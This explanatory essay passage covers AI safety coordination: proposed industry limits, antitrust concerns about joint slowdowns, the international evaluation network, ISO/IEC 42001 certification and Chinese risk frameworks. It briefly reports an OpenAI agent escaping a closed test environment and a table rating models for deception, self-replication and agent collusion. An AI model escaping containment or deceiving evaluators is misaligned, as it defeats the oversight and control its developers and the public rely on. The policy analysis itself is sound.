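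Altman and Brockman's argument for shared rules is much like the one in the table. In September, when one of its agents escaped from a closed test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. The company says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". The pause would have put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had been bound to pause in the same circumstances.

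The proposal doesn't yet include the parts that would make such a promise credible. Constantin notes that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Its suggested measure is perplexity, which is a poor way to express a limit relative to human performance because language models have long been better than people at predicting text.

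Some researchers would still like AI companies to act before governments do. The Decoder reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, would prefer the companies to design ways of coordinating voluntarily before the US government steps in. Companies know better than officials which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in choosing limits that their next models will pass.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

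Competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, whatever their reasons. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that an agreement to progress more slowly gives subscribers less for their money (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

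The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They would therefore allow only independent slowdowns, which companies have the least reason to choose because a company acting alone faces the disadvantages in the table.

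Good intentions may not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. There is also reason to be suspicious of joint safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls.

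Agreements on measurement are much safer legally than agreements on the speed of development. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition, and a 2004 law limits the damages that standards organisations may owe if they notify the government of their work. Two developers that agree on how to grade a biology test can still compete on everything else, but if they agree not to sell a model that scores above 80%, they restrict what customers can buy. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose are closer to that kind of restriction.

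Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem. He wrote that the government didn't need to take part in talks between companies but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work could begin without an exemption or new legislation. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

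Officials can revise guidance, and it is less likely to shelter a cartel. It could tell companies, for example, that they may exchange test methods but not release dates. However, neither guidance nor a promise by the Justice Department not to sue would stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. The companies would need an act of Congress for that. Guidance is therefore probably enough for shared tests, but it would be safer for the government to set limits on capability than for companies to agree on them. That looks unlikely for now, since Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

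### A network of institutes without powers

Governments cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, not including China. The network took its present name around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name refers to measurement instead of safety institutes. Members can agree on measurement without agreeing on how to regulate AI. They also have separate interests, and NIST says that its AI centre will use the network's discussions to advocate for those of the US.

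The members have run several tests together. They tried out a common approach on one of Meta's Llama models in the first, in late 2024. Singapore led a second exercise, in which institutes gave two openly available models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili and Telugu. Both the models' safeguards and the AI judges that graded the answers worked unevenly across languages. A third exercise tested agents for leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises came before the network's July 2026 guidance, so they can't show how closely institutes agree when they all follow it.

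The guidance is for outside evaluators, but Britain now also wants to develop practices for AI developers, because some risks appear during development. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't trying to impose requirements, and that the results could later feed into formal standards.

The network has no power over its members either. When the US administration asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute, the network could not overrule the request, even though both countries are members.

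In July 2026, Altman proposed a stronger arrangement, an international body that could govern AI companies and protect against unsafe racing (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one example to follow. Its inspectors can visit nuclear sites because governments have signed agreements that let them in, but no government has signed a similar agreement for AI laboratories.

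### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

China takes part in ISO and IEC, where it has one vote on AI standards, the same as the United States or Kenya. A country that votes for an international standard doesn't have to adopt it, but World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, as a national standard with the same content.

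To become certified, a company first decides which of its products and activities the certificate will cover. It then assesses their risks and effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with them. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any out. An auditor reviews the documents, checks whether staff follow them, and normally returns every year. After three years, the company needs a new full audit.

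A certificate is therefore evidence about the developer's procedures, not about the biology model's risk. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that accepts 500 units of expected harm a year and one that accepts 50,000 could both be certified.

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The gap in its filters against help with biological weapons lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, within the usual life of a certificate. The certificate may not have covered the affected contractor chats, and an audit can only sample a company's work. Either way, a customer who relied on the certificate would not have learned about the gap.

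### Standards and red lines in China

In China, national standards marked GB are compulsory and those marked GB/T are recommended. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, does much of the work on AI safety. The industry ministry set up a separate committee for AI standards in December 2024.

TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which became the basis of a recommended national standard (GB/T) in 2025, sets numerical pass marks, which most Western standards lack. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample that it should answer. Officials rely on these requirements when companies register public chatbots,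 so even a recommended standard can be hard to avoid.

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to make the pass mark a meaningful test, because a service with a true rate of 88% would pass only about 3% of the time. But the requirements mainly concern forbidden or harmful content, including political content, so a chatbot could pass easily even if its model had dangerous abilities in biology or hacking.

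A framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, uses red lines to mark intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings based on concrete threat scenarios. Assessors place the lines by considering where people will use the model, who might cause harm, and what the model makes possible. A model in the green zone can go into normal use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone requires a halt to development or deployment until the risk is under control.

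In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab applied the framework to 18 Chinese, American and French models available by 10 July 2025 and found that none crossed a red line.

| Risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None crossed the yellow line |
| Deception and self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
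| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

The results are now old, especially for cyberattacks, since OpenAI has given two later models its highest cyber rating. They are more useful for comparing Chinese thresholds with Western ones. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while the Shanghai thresholds also depend on the attacker and the setting. The same model could therefore be in different zones inside a laboratory and on an open website. The consequences differ less than the wording. A Shanghai red rating means stopping only until the developer has reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI likewise tightened its controls on Astra and paused some work before continuing.

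The frameworks also list different risks. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Three months later, the Shanghai tests put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion. The EU's code of practice requires developers to consider harmful manipulation, so the Chinese framework is closer to the EU's approach on this subject than OpenAI's is.

No Chinese developer has to use the framework, and the AI Safety Index found no published safety framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. New national standards may change that. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. It is still unclear whether the standards will include thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

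### Accepting another country's test results

Two countries could accept each other's measurements without sharing a threshold for requiring safeguards. Suppose laboratories in Shanghai and London both find that a model answers 80% of the questions on a biology test correctly. If Britain required safeguards at 70% and China at 85%, only Britain would require them for this model, and neither government would need to repeat the test.

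Each government would first need to know that the other had tested the same system. A chatbot may have different filters in different countries, so each test report would have to identify the model version, safeguards and tools. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes reporting principles that would make results easier to compare across evaluators at developers, governments and independent groups.

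Both governments would also need evidence that the laboratories were competent. Accreditation bodies in China, Britain, the United States and many other countries already belong to an arrangement under which they check one another's work and accept results from laboratories the others have accredited. Extending this arrangement to AI tests would require agreed methods and comparisons in which laboratories test the same model and compare their scores.

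Getting countries to trust one another's test results is harder. Around thirty countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but in general only for the lower levels of assurance or for product types with requirements agreed in advance. China isn't a member. Tests of AI models for weapons capabilities would be even harder to share, because they may use classified questions, and a developer would have to let a foreign laboratory work on a model without its safeguards.

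Openly published models are a practical place to start, because laboratories in both countries can download identical copies without asking permission. If the laboratories ran the same harmless questions and their scores differed by more than chance would explain, they could compare transcripts and find the cause without revealing secrets.
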